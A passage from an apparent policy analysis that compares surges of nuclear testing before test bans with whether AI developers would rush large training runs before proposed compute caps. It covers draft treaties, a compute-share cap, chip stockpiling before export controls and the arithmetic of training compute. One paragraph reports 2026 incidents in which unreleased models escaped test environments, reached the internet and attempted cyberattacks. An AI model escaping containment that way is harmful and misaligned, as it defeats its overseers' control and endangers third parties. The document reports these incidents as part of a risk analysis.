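| Pacific and Nevada years alternate at their 1956 and 1957 levels | 50 | +27 | 68 | +9 |
| They alternate and keep rising | 76 | +1 | 118 | −41 |

Estimates range from 32 more tests than would be expected without a coming ban to 41 fewer. Most of that gap depends on whether we assume testing would have kept rising. The rising trend is based on only two increases, but testing probably would have kept growing, so the lower estimates seem more realistic.

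Even a perfect baseline would not reveal the number of additional tests. Let *N* be the number of tests the country would have carried out without a halt, *L* the number of those it lost for good, and *A* the number of additional tests. Brought-forward tests drop out, because they only move within the period. The actual total is then *N* − *L* + *A*, which gives

*A* = 77 − *N* + *L*.

We can't infer *L* from the yearly counts. If *N* is 68 and the country lost no tests, nine of the 77 tests were additional. If it lost 20 tests and never conducted them later, 29 were additional. If *N* is 118, the country must have lost at least 41 tests, but some of the 77 could still have been additional.

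American testing rose from 32 tests in 1957 to 47 in 1964 (counting joint tests with Britain). If it had risen steadily, there would have been 237 tests from 1958 to 1963. There were actually 232, so the surge and the rebound together added almost as many tests as the halt removed. The match is partly luck, because the arms race and the 1963 treaty also affected the number of tests in 1964.

The government's own plans provide a baseline that doesn't rely on a trend. It comes to 44 tests: the 25 first proposed for the Pacific, about 14 approved for Nevada in January, the three Argus tests, and two small ones early in the year. The United States carried out 33 more than that, ten in the Pacific and 23 in Nevada. The excess could be larger, because the January plan may already have allowed for a halt.

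Most of those 33 tests look like they were brought forward. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, at least 29 of the 37 tests in Nevada that autumn involved no more than seven types of device. The laboratories were trying to finish a few existing designs, and retested them when they failed. If the laboratories had mainly been adding tests they would never otherwise have run, the devices would probably have been more varied.

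### What else could explain the testing?

Governments also test more because of an arms race, a new generation of warheads, good weather or another country's tests. Heavy testing can itself make a ban more likely, because it creates fallout and public anger.

Besides the expected ban, the main possible explanation for the extra US tests in 1958 is the arms race that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a moratorium became more likely in late 1957, at about the same time. The plan for 25 Pacific tests came before both, so either could explain why the number rose to 35. The tests added in Nevada are easier to attribute to the coming halt, because the request for the first of them cited it.

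The dates also suggest a deadline. Of the 37 Nevada tests, 21 took place in the second half of October, including 17 in the last nine days of the month. It is hard to see why an arms race would concentrate tests in late October, though it might explain a busy year.

However, bunching is weaker evidence than it looks. In the autumn of 1961, when no ban was due, the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in 65 days by NRDC's list, and it too fired 17 in the last nine days. The documents are better evidence than the dates of the tests, but they also need some caution, since a laboratory that wants more tests has good reason to mention a coming ban in its request.

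The 19 Soviet tests between 30 September and 25 October 1958 could have been a race to beat the deadline, a reply to Western tests or a normal Arctic testing season. All were on Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union had also tested in the autumn of 1957 and where constant darkness sets in around mid-November. The season cannot be the whole explanation, because crews had carried out five tests there in February and March 1958. No known Soviet document shows which explanation is right.

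The burst of tests before the Soviet Union's own halt that spring fits the idea of a rush to beat a deadline somewhat better. The Russian list has eight tests between 13 and 22 March, two more than American monitors had counted, and then none for six months.

The Berlin crisis and each side's wish to respond to the other's tests explain the start of the 1961–62 wave of testing better than a coming ban does. Burr and Montford observe that pressure on both sides for more testing ended the moratorium and then shaped the 1963 treaty. In their account the testing influenced the ban, so its timing just before the ban is weak evidence that a coming ban prompted it.

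A new generation of American warheads could also explain the large tests of 1974–76. Norris and Cochran think it likely that the laboratories tested the basic designs for the MX, Trident II and improved Minuteman III warheads at full yield before the limit began. The first production MX warhead did not appear until April 1986. The new missiles explain why the laboratories wanted these designs, but the deadline better explains why they tested at least one of them at full yield a decade before production.

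The size of this surge depends heavily on the baseline. By Norris and Cochran's estimates, American tests released about 4.3 megatons a year in 1975 and 1976, nearly six times the average for 1972–74. But the average for 1968–71 was 3.9 megatons, so by that standard the last two years were fairly normal. (A single huge test in Alaska accounts for most of the 1971 figure.)

Soviet tests released 8.2 megatons in 1973, 3.6 in 1974 and 4.4 in 1975, according to NRDC. The 1973 peak came before the two governments had agreed to seek a yield limit. The Soviet total for all of 1976 was about half a megaton, whereas the United States released nearly 4 megatons in the last three months before the deadline. The Soviet Union may have tested more large devices than usual in 1974 and 1975, but it did not join the American rush in the final months.

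France started testing again because its president changed, and it set itself a limit and an end date because a ban was coming. Without the ban, France might well have tested more. At its 1988–91 rate, it would have carried out about 29 tests in the four years before the 1996 treaty, but it carried out six.

New missiles and the dispute over Taiwan could also have led China to test more, although its designers' 1986 warning suggests that the ban was a reason. The size of the surge is less certain. At its 1980s rate, China would have carried out about three tests in the four-year window, so its seven were about four more than expected. At its 1970s rate, it would have carried out six, so the surge would be only one test.

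### Deadlines that nobody remembers

A history of test surges naturally concentrates on deadlines that produced one. A fairer method is to list every government that faced each limit. Three faced the 1958 halt and the same three the 1963 treaty. Two faced the yield limit, and five faced the 1996 treaty. (This leaves out India, which refused to sign.) That makes 13 cases:

- Four had a surge with good evidence that the deadline contributed: the United States in 1958 and 1974–76, and France and China before 1996.
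- Three are unclear: the Soviet Union and Britain in 1958, and the Soviet Union in 1974–76.
- Six had no surge: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1963, and the United States, Russia and Britain before 1996.

A clear surge happened in about a third of cases, or just over half if all the unclear ones are counted as surges. If the 13 cases were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a clear surge would be 9 to 61 percent. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases are far from independent. There were only four deadlines and five countries, Britain needed American permission to test, and the nuclear powers watched and copied each other.

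This list still leaves out bans that governments expected but never got, such as the full test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate from 1977 to 1980. In Fedchenko's figures, American tests fell from 20 in 1977 to 14 in 1980. Soviet tests rose from 21 in 1976 to 31 in both 1978 and 1979, then fell to 24 in 1980. Nine of the 31 in each of those years were industrial explosions, for purposes such as making underground storage cavities, but the number of other tests still rose from 17 in 1977 to 22. If the talks had succeeded in 1980, historians might now describe this as a Soviet surge before the ban, but because the talks failed, few people have looked for a cause.

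### How secure is each explanation?

The testing below is ranked by how well a coming ban explains it, from best to worst. The ranking somewhat favours American cases because the United States has published far more of its internal papers than the Soviet Union or China.

1. **Large American tests, 1975–76.** The government planned this surge and the deadline together.
2. **The tests added in Nevada in autumn 1958.** The link to the halt is documented, but it is unclear how many of the tests were additional.
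3. **The last French series.** The motive was public, but some of the tests were left over from 1992.
4. **The Chinese tests of 1992–96.** There is good evidence of motive, mostly second-hand, and the number of tests it explains depends on the baseline.
5. **The growth of the American Pacific series in 1958.** Nobody can separate the effect of the expected halt from that of Sputnik.
6. **The Soviet tests of 1958.** The dates fit a race, especially in March, but no internal document confirms one.
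7. **The tests of late 1962.** Both governments were discussing a date for stopping, but their series were already under way.
8. **Large Soviet tests, 1974–75.** The increase began too early for the yield limit to explain it.
9. **The tests of 1961.** No deadline existed.

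## What AI compute caps are proposed, and when would they start?

No international limit on AI training compute exists as of December 2026, so developers have no starting date to race against. The most detailed of several proposals is a 2025 draft agreement that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A plan from November 2026 would instead limit the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable, and its designers modelled a start in January 2027.

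### The calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). In the statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a cap. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

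The heads of the companies went further in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek an arrangement with China. He said pacing did not mean halting model training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours. It was unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

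David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei partly shared the worry, writing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

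### Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that US and Chinese officials had just discussed AI's risks in the two countries' first dialogue on AI, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

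The two governments did agree to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese one refers to AI. The White House promised another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

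Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had nevertheless agreed to establish some basic safeguards. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said one point of agreement was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule does not limit AI training.

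An incident channel is a long way from a compute cap, but it does resemble the first steps in the draft agreement of 2025.

### A ban on large training runs

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans, published a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

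The draft cites the 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical limit, but the AI limit would be much stricter. Most American tests were already smaller than 150 kilotons, whereas a limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. For the same reason, they would ban research into more efficient training.

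Neither the article on training nor the staged plan in the appendix gives a starting date. The plan begins with declarations, information sharing and research on verification. The two countries would then open secure channels and notify each other before major training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them before the ban took effect. Scher and colleagues offer this as one possible path and do not estimate how long each stage would take.

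Developers would therefore have plenty of warning. The appendix suggests that companies could prepare for inspections once they know the agreement is coming. Advance notification would let governments see a rush of large training runs, but neither the training article nor the staged plan has a rule to prevent such a rush.

Several of the draft's other terms affect how much a developer would gain by hurrying:

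- **Existing models.** Companies could go on using models trained before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them, so Scher and colleagues thought a ban on their use would be unworkable. Further training of an old model could use no more than 10^23 FLOP.
- **Runs in progress.** A government that discovered a run above the limit would have to report and halt it. The run could resume only with the coalition's approval. There is no separate rule for a run that began legally and was unfinished on the starting day. The developer might be able to keep the half-trained model and add up to 10^23 FLOP, since the draft treats any training of an older AI as further training.
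- **New methods.** Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. A developer that found a better training method just before the deadline might not be allowed to use it in those runs.
- **Later changes.** The head of the coalition's technical body could tighten the compute limit immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Developers would have no chance to hurry before a change like that.

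The draft's rules for the days just after the start are more careful. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The unit is Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. This order makes sense because 100,000 of these chips running at full speed would reach the limit in under three hours, while 100 would need about 117 days.

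Its rules for leaving are also stricter than its rules for joining. A country would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. These rules are meant to stop a country from racing ahead once it leaves.

### An earlier draft that also banned old models

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, had proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. Their treaty would ban possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them, with no exemption for existing models. A developer that finished such a model just before the treaty took effect would have to give it up. That removes most of the reason to hurry, provided governments could enforce the ban, which would be hard for models that people had already downloaded.

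The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, ten days less than the notice before the 1958 moratorium. It would bind only the countries that had joined. If the United States ratified later, American developers would have 30 days before it applied to them. In practice they would have longer to prepare, because they could follow the negotiations and the vote.

Sixty days is long enough for a developer with everything ready to complete a very large training run. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, roughly 250 times the limit. The treaty has no rule on rushing to train models before it takes effect, or on runs that started legally and are still unfinished when it does. It requires governments to have emergency plans for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit.

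### A limit on the share of compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a different kind of plan on 18 November 2026. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean propose that companies move computing power away from "capabilities" work, which includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms and preparing training data. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

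Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities work. A 15 percent cap would cut that by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay explosive AI self-improvement by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

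The plan depends on audited disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the plan's own website, suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

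January 2027 was only about six weeks after publication, but it is a modeling assumption that nobody has adopted as a deadline. The plan could also begin voluntarily, with each company choosing its own start date and able to finish important work first. The Soviet Union may have finished important nuclear tests in the same way before it unilaterally halted testing in March 1958.

Existing models could stay in use, since serving customers is one of the purposes the plan favours. A training run in progress could also continue, but its compute would count towards the 15 percent, so the company might have to slow it down or cancel other research. The steps for logging, classifying and disclosing compute include no special rule for runs already under way and no rule against rushing before the cap starts. But if disclosures began before the cap, outsiders could see the share of a company's compute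 going to capabilities rise as the cap approached.

| Proposal | What it limits | Start | Models from before the start | Runs in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run, to 10^24 FLOP | No date given | Legal to use, with little further training | Must halt if above the limit |
| Miotti and Wasil | Each model, to 10^24 FLOP | 60 days after the second ratification | Illegal above the limit | No separate rule |
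| Larsen and Dean | Capabilities work, to 15 percent of a company's compute | January 2027 in their model | Legal to use | Count towards the 15 percent |

### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, Amodei made a narrower proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on the use of AI to build better AI. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would limit how a company uses a finished model, not how much compute it uses to train one.

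Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14 days to slowing down to 85.

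### Why the form of the cap matters

A cap on the compute used in each training run gives a developer a reason to finish its largest run before the deadline, particularly if it can keep the model afterwards. The company needs to have enough chips in one project in time, but it does not have to change the rest of its business. After the deadline, it can still do any number of smaller runs, subject to the rules that apply to them.

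A cap on the share of compute sets no fixed limit on the size of a training run. A company with a million H100s could use 15 percent of them for one 90-day run. At half their top speed, those chips would perform about 5.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly 600 times the limit in the draft agreement. The company would therefore have less need to finish a giant model before the cap took effect.

A company would still have reason to do more research before the cap began. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example raised the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 80 percent for the last six weeks, the extra research would equal almost a week of work by all its chips. Under the cap, that much research would take more than six weeks. The company could free up the chips by serving fewer customers for a while, and the algorithms and data it produced would remain useful after the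 cap began.

The company could also buy more chips, because 15 percent of a larger total allows more capabilities work. It would need about 4.3 times as many chips to do as much of this work as it did at 64 percent. A limit on the total FLOP a company spends on capabilities work would prevent this, but it would have to specify a number for each company.

A share cap could also be followed by a cap on training runs. Larsen and Dean name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement as one possible use of the year they hope to gain. Developers would have up to a year's notice of a ban on large training runs, and the share cap would limit how much they could do in the meantime. But 15 percent of a big company's chips would still be enough to train models far above the coming limit.

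## Would AI developers race before a compute cap?

At least one leading developer would probably race if the cap limited individual training runs, began on a known date and left existing models in use. Before most of the nuclear testing deadlines, at least one government tested faster, and Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up on AI hardware when they expected the United States to restrict sales. But a developer's chips limit how much it can speed up, and some governments that had a last chance to test did not take it.

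### What the test record predicts

The predictions in this table apply to a cap of that kind with at least two months' notice. The percentages are rough judgements because the record covers only four deadlines and five countries.

| Prediction | Main supporting episode | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one leading developer hurries a large training run | The American surges of 1958 and 1975–76 | 85 percent |
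| At least one leading developer that could hurry does not | The United States, 1993–96 | 70 percent |
| Longer notice leads to larger runs, not just more of them | Twelve large American tests in 1975–76, after small ones in autumn 1958 | 80 percent |
| Developers that are behind hurry more, for their size, than the leaders | China, 1993–96 | 60 percent |
| Developers move effort into whatever the cap leaves legal | Underground testing after 1963 | 90 percent |
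| A pause with no plan for what follows ends in a rebound | The tests of 1961–62 | 65 percent |

Only about a third of the governments that faced a nuclear deadline clearly tested more before it. But a single government can start a race, and at least one clearly tested more before three of the four deadlines. The exception was 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union had just finished huge test series and had results to study. AI developers are rarely in that position, since they usually have another model in development.

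The same point makes restraint less likely. When Clinton turned down the 15 tests he was allowed in 1993, the United States had no new warhead in development. Every leading AI company still has more to build, so one that held back would have to do so for safety or its reputation, or because it doubted that the cap would hold.

The length of notice matters because large projects take time to prepare. With ten weeks' notice, the American laboratories fired small devices that were nearly ready, and with 21 months they prepared big ones. AI developers with ten weeks would likewise finish or extend runs already under way, since buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. Experience with smaller runs also helps. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year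 earlier. A developer that jumped straight to the largest run its chips allowed might waste much of that compute.

There is little evidence about whether developers that are behind would race before a cap. China had reason to hurry its nuclear tests because it learned more from each one than the United States did, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an AI deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But India had even more to learn and called off its tests in 1995, and the largest surges came from the country that had tested most. A developer that is behind can also catch up more cheaply by downloading other people's models.

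Rebounds are not automatic either. The Soviet Union did not make up for lost time after its 1985–87 testing halt, because Gorbachev wanted goodwill abroad. Rebounds may be more likely in AI, since companies can keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, developers would restart with the equivalent of about ten times as much compute.

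Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that such an "overhang" could harm a society that had not adapted to the progress stored up in it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

### How much computing fits into ten weeks

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and suppose the run achieves 40 percent of that. Over the 70 days of notice given in 1958, they would perform

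100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 70 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 240 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

Several companies now have far more than 100,000 chips at one site. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and permits that, at the end of November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. Oracle's Abilene site, which serves OpenAI, was second with 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, was third with 818,000. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had about 770,000 each.

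China's largest sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Horinger, one of the biggest, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The next table shows how many times each number of chips could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP, again at 40 percent of top speed. The last column uses the notice period for the yield limit, from July 1974 to March 1976.

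| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 14 days | 70 days | 637 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 22 |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 39 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 48 | 240 | 2,200 |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 710 | 3,600 | 32,000 |

With longer notice, a developer would also have time to add chips. The computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer that started with 100,000 chips and grew at that rate would have about 800,000 after 637 days. Its total computation over the period would be about 7,400 times the limit, compared with 2,200 times if it added no chips.

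These multiples show how low the limit is compared with the chips that companies already own, but they don't measure a rush. A company with 100,000 chips in constant use performs about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in any ten weeks, whether or not a cap is coming. Only the operations that the company would otherwise have used for something else or put off until later count as a rush.

Which developers have a reason to hurry also depends on the level of the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a firm limit on training compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. In 70 days, 100,000 chips would reach only a quarter of the highest limit, so their owner could carry on as before, whereas Colossus 2 could reach more than three times that limit.

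Under a cap of 10^24, by contrast, 1,000 chips would pass the limit in 29 days. According to Epoch AI's work on lead times, customers can rent enough computing for a run of about that size at a few days' notice or less. A cap this low could tempt hundreds of companies and research groups to race, whereas only five countries had to decide whether to hurry before the 1996 test ban.

### Where a training run differs from a test

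A nuclear test produces knowledge. A training run also produces a model that its owner can copy and sell, which makes hurrying more attractive if the law lets existing models stay in use. In the first section's inequality, a laboratory hurries when *V* − *C* > (1 − *p*)(*V* + *W*). With *V* = 10, *W* = 3 and *C* = 2, that happened once *p*, the probability that the ban would arrive and hold, exceeded about 38 percent. The owner of a grandfathered model gains something extra if the cap holds, because competitors may no longer build anything as large. Call this gain *R*. The developer now hurries when

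*V* + *pR* − *C* > (1 − *p*)(*V* + *W*).

If *R* is 10, the developer hurries once *p* exceeds about 22 percent.

Suppose instead that the cap also forbids using models trained above the limit. The early model then has value only if the cap fails, and the condition becomes (1 − *p*)*V* − *C* > (1 − *p*)(*V* + *W*), which is never true. Real developers would still gain a little by hurrying, since their staff would keep what they had learned. But whether developers may keep using old models probably affects the incentive to rush more than the length of the notice period does.

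The deadline would also apply to the further training that developers do after the main run to make a model useful and safe. The draft agreement allows older models only 10^23 FLOP of further training, about 0.04 percent of the 70-day run in the example. A developer would have to finish nearly all of this training before the cap began, or accept a cruder product.

The supply of chips limits how sharply a company can speed up. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company already uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. Even if it stopped serving customers, it could increase that work by only a little more than half. By contrast, the United States carried out more than three times as many nuclear tests in 1958 as its yearly average for the previous three years. Data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of the power they could, so there is some slack in the hardware, but part of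 that gap reflects unavoidable maintenance. The company could, however, use the chips it normally divides among many smaller runs for one giant run.

A developer could also rent more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that large data centres hold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, and one developer in a hurry could outbid other customers for some of it. If every developer tried this at once, prices would rise and most would get less than they wanted.

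Unlike weapons laboratories, AI companies answer to investors, who could either discourage or encourage a race. Chips that a company moves to a last big training run stop earning money from customers, and a hurried run may fail. But investors have paid for a great many chips and would like to own a model that nobody would be allowed to surpass. If a competitor trained such a model, a board that had held back would also have to explain why.

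Other countries could detect large nuclear tests from far away, while a training run leaves few signs outside the building. Satellite images of Horinger show cooling towers and even moving fans, but not what the chips are computing. A developer that rushed in secret would harm its reputation less than one that rushed openly, and others might rush because they wrongly suspected a rival of rushing.

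*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article from AI Frontiers, offers a more hopeful view of detection, arguing that inspectors who could examine hardware and question staff would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible once a cap is in force, but during the notice period the inspectors might not have arrived yet, and the runs would still be legal.

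The most worrying difference is that a model developed in a hurry can itself be the danger the cap is meant to prevent. When a test failed in 1958, the laboratory lost a device and sometimes spread fallout. Salib and Goldstein describe several incidents in 2026 in which powerful, unreleased models escaped from closed test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A company with ten weeks to finish a model has a reason to cut short the checks that might reveal such behaviour. If it found a fault after the deadline, the limit on further training could make the fault harder to fix. Developers may consider this risk, but they would probably give it too little weight because much of the harm would fall on other people.

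### Are nuclear analogies misleading?

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. Gibbons finds them useful for showing how much power a few individuals hold, but cites two experts who think there is no nuclear parallel to releasing a powerful technology that the public can use and improve. AI may cause harm through many users over a long time, whereas missiles could launch within minutes of a president's order.

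Critics can also argue that the sample of governments may be too small and unusual to support conclusions about companies. Five governments made nearly all the decisions about testing before a ban, and none of them had customers, shareholders or rivals that could copy the product over the internet. The comparison could also do harm by helping to cause the rush it predicts. Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and officials who think in those terms may treat a cap as the deadline in an arms race.

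Defenders of the comparison can reply that a model needs to resemble a bomb only slightly for it to hold. A rush can occur whenever an activity takes preparation, gives a lasting advantage over rivals and becomes illegal on a known date. Large training runs fit that description. They also depend on large stocks of chips from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith argues gives governments considerable leverage over them. And because people can use and improve a trained model, finishing one early is worth more than getting a test result early, which strengthens the prediction of a rush.

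The critics have a better case about restraint. The governments that held back in the 1990s were worried about treaties, sanctions and their standing abroad. Companies may respond differently to those pressures, so the record is a better guide to why developers would hurry than to why they would stop.

### What Chinese companies did before export controls

No government has capped training compute, but the United States has restricted sales of AI hardware to China several times since 2022, and buyers often saw the limits coming. In August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order. About 100,000 A800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier American rules, accounted for $1 billion of this, according to that month's Reuters report *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips*. The companies feared that new rules would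 ban the A800 too, according to Data Center Dynamics, and had ordered the other $4 billion of chips for 2024.

The new rules came in October 2023 and were to take effect after 30 days. Nvidia tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before then, Fortune (2023) reported. The government then told the company that the rules applied immediately, which put more than $5 billion of deliveries at risk. In 2022, the government had also sent letters restricting Nvidia and some other companies before it published the general rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

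The clearest rush involved high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Huawei, Baidu and others began buying more of it from Samsung early in 2024, and China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year, according to a Reuters story in The Manila Times (2024). The United States announced controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China seven million stacks between those dates, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly.

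Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, add that Chinese companies had already bought six million stacks during the nine months in which the US signaled that controls were coming. They attribute all six million to Samsung, but Patel and colleagues reach a similar total of 13 million only by including other suppliers. On either account, deliveries in the last month were at least ten times the earlier monthly rate. That multiple may be somewhat too high. Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as possible throughout the quarter, so some of the seven million stacks may have left before the announcement.

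The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but it did not free China from the controls. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of memory by the end of that year and its leading memory producer, CXMT, to make only about two million stacks in 2026.

CXMT expected the United States to blacklist it, so it bought years' worth of manufacturing tools in 2024, but the government left it off the list. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching controls about six months after the United States, or not at all, and Chinese companies used the gap to place rush orders there. A compute cap that began on different dates in different countries would give developers a similar opening if they could move their runs abroad.

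In early 2025, Chinese companies rushed to buy the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to a Nikkei Asia report on KrASIA. One source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts Chinese companies' orders in the first three months of the year at $16 billion or more.

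The United States required a licence from 9 April. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the new requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. So less than a third of the reported orders, by value, were filled in time. The recent success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had also increased demand for computing, independently of the deadline. But an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had expected the curb and stockpiled for it.

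These purchases are good evidence that AI companies react to expected limits, even when they do not know the date. They also show that supply and sudden rule changes can cut a rush short. They are less direct evidence about training runs, because a stored chip keeps most of its value, while a training run requires the developer to choose what to train. Buying chips was also legal and did little harm to the companies' reputations at home. Because only companies supplying China faced the limits, the episode cannot show whether developers that are behind would rush more than leaders.

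### Developers that slowed down

Some developers have recently chosen to go slower. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests that companies don't always train as fast as they can.

The delay is only weak evidence of how developers would act before a cap, though, because Anthropic was not facing one. A company whose computing capacity doubles every seven months can start a run six weeks later with about 15 percent more chips, so a short delay sets it back less than it seems. If a cap were about to begin, the same delay could prevent the company from training the model at all. France, for example, halted its nuclear tests when no treaty was imminent and resumed them as a ban approached.

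Voluntary pauses show that a company can interrupt an expensive programme for safety, which makes it more likely that at least one developer would hold back. But a developer that saw its competitors hurrying before a deadline would be under more pressure than Anthropic was in November.

### Which starting terms might reduce a rush?

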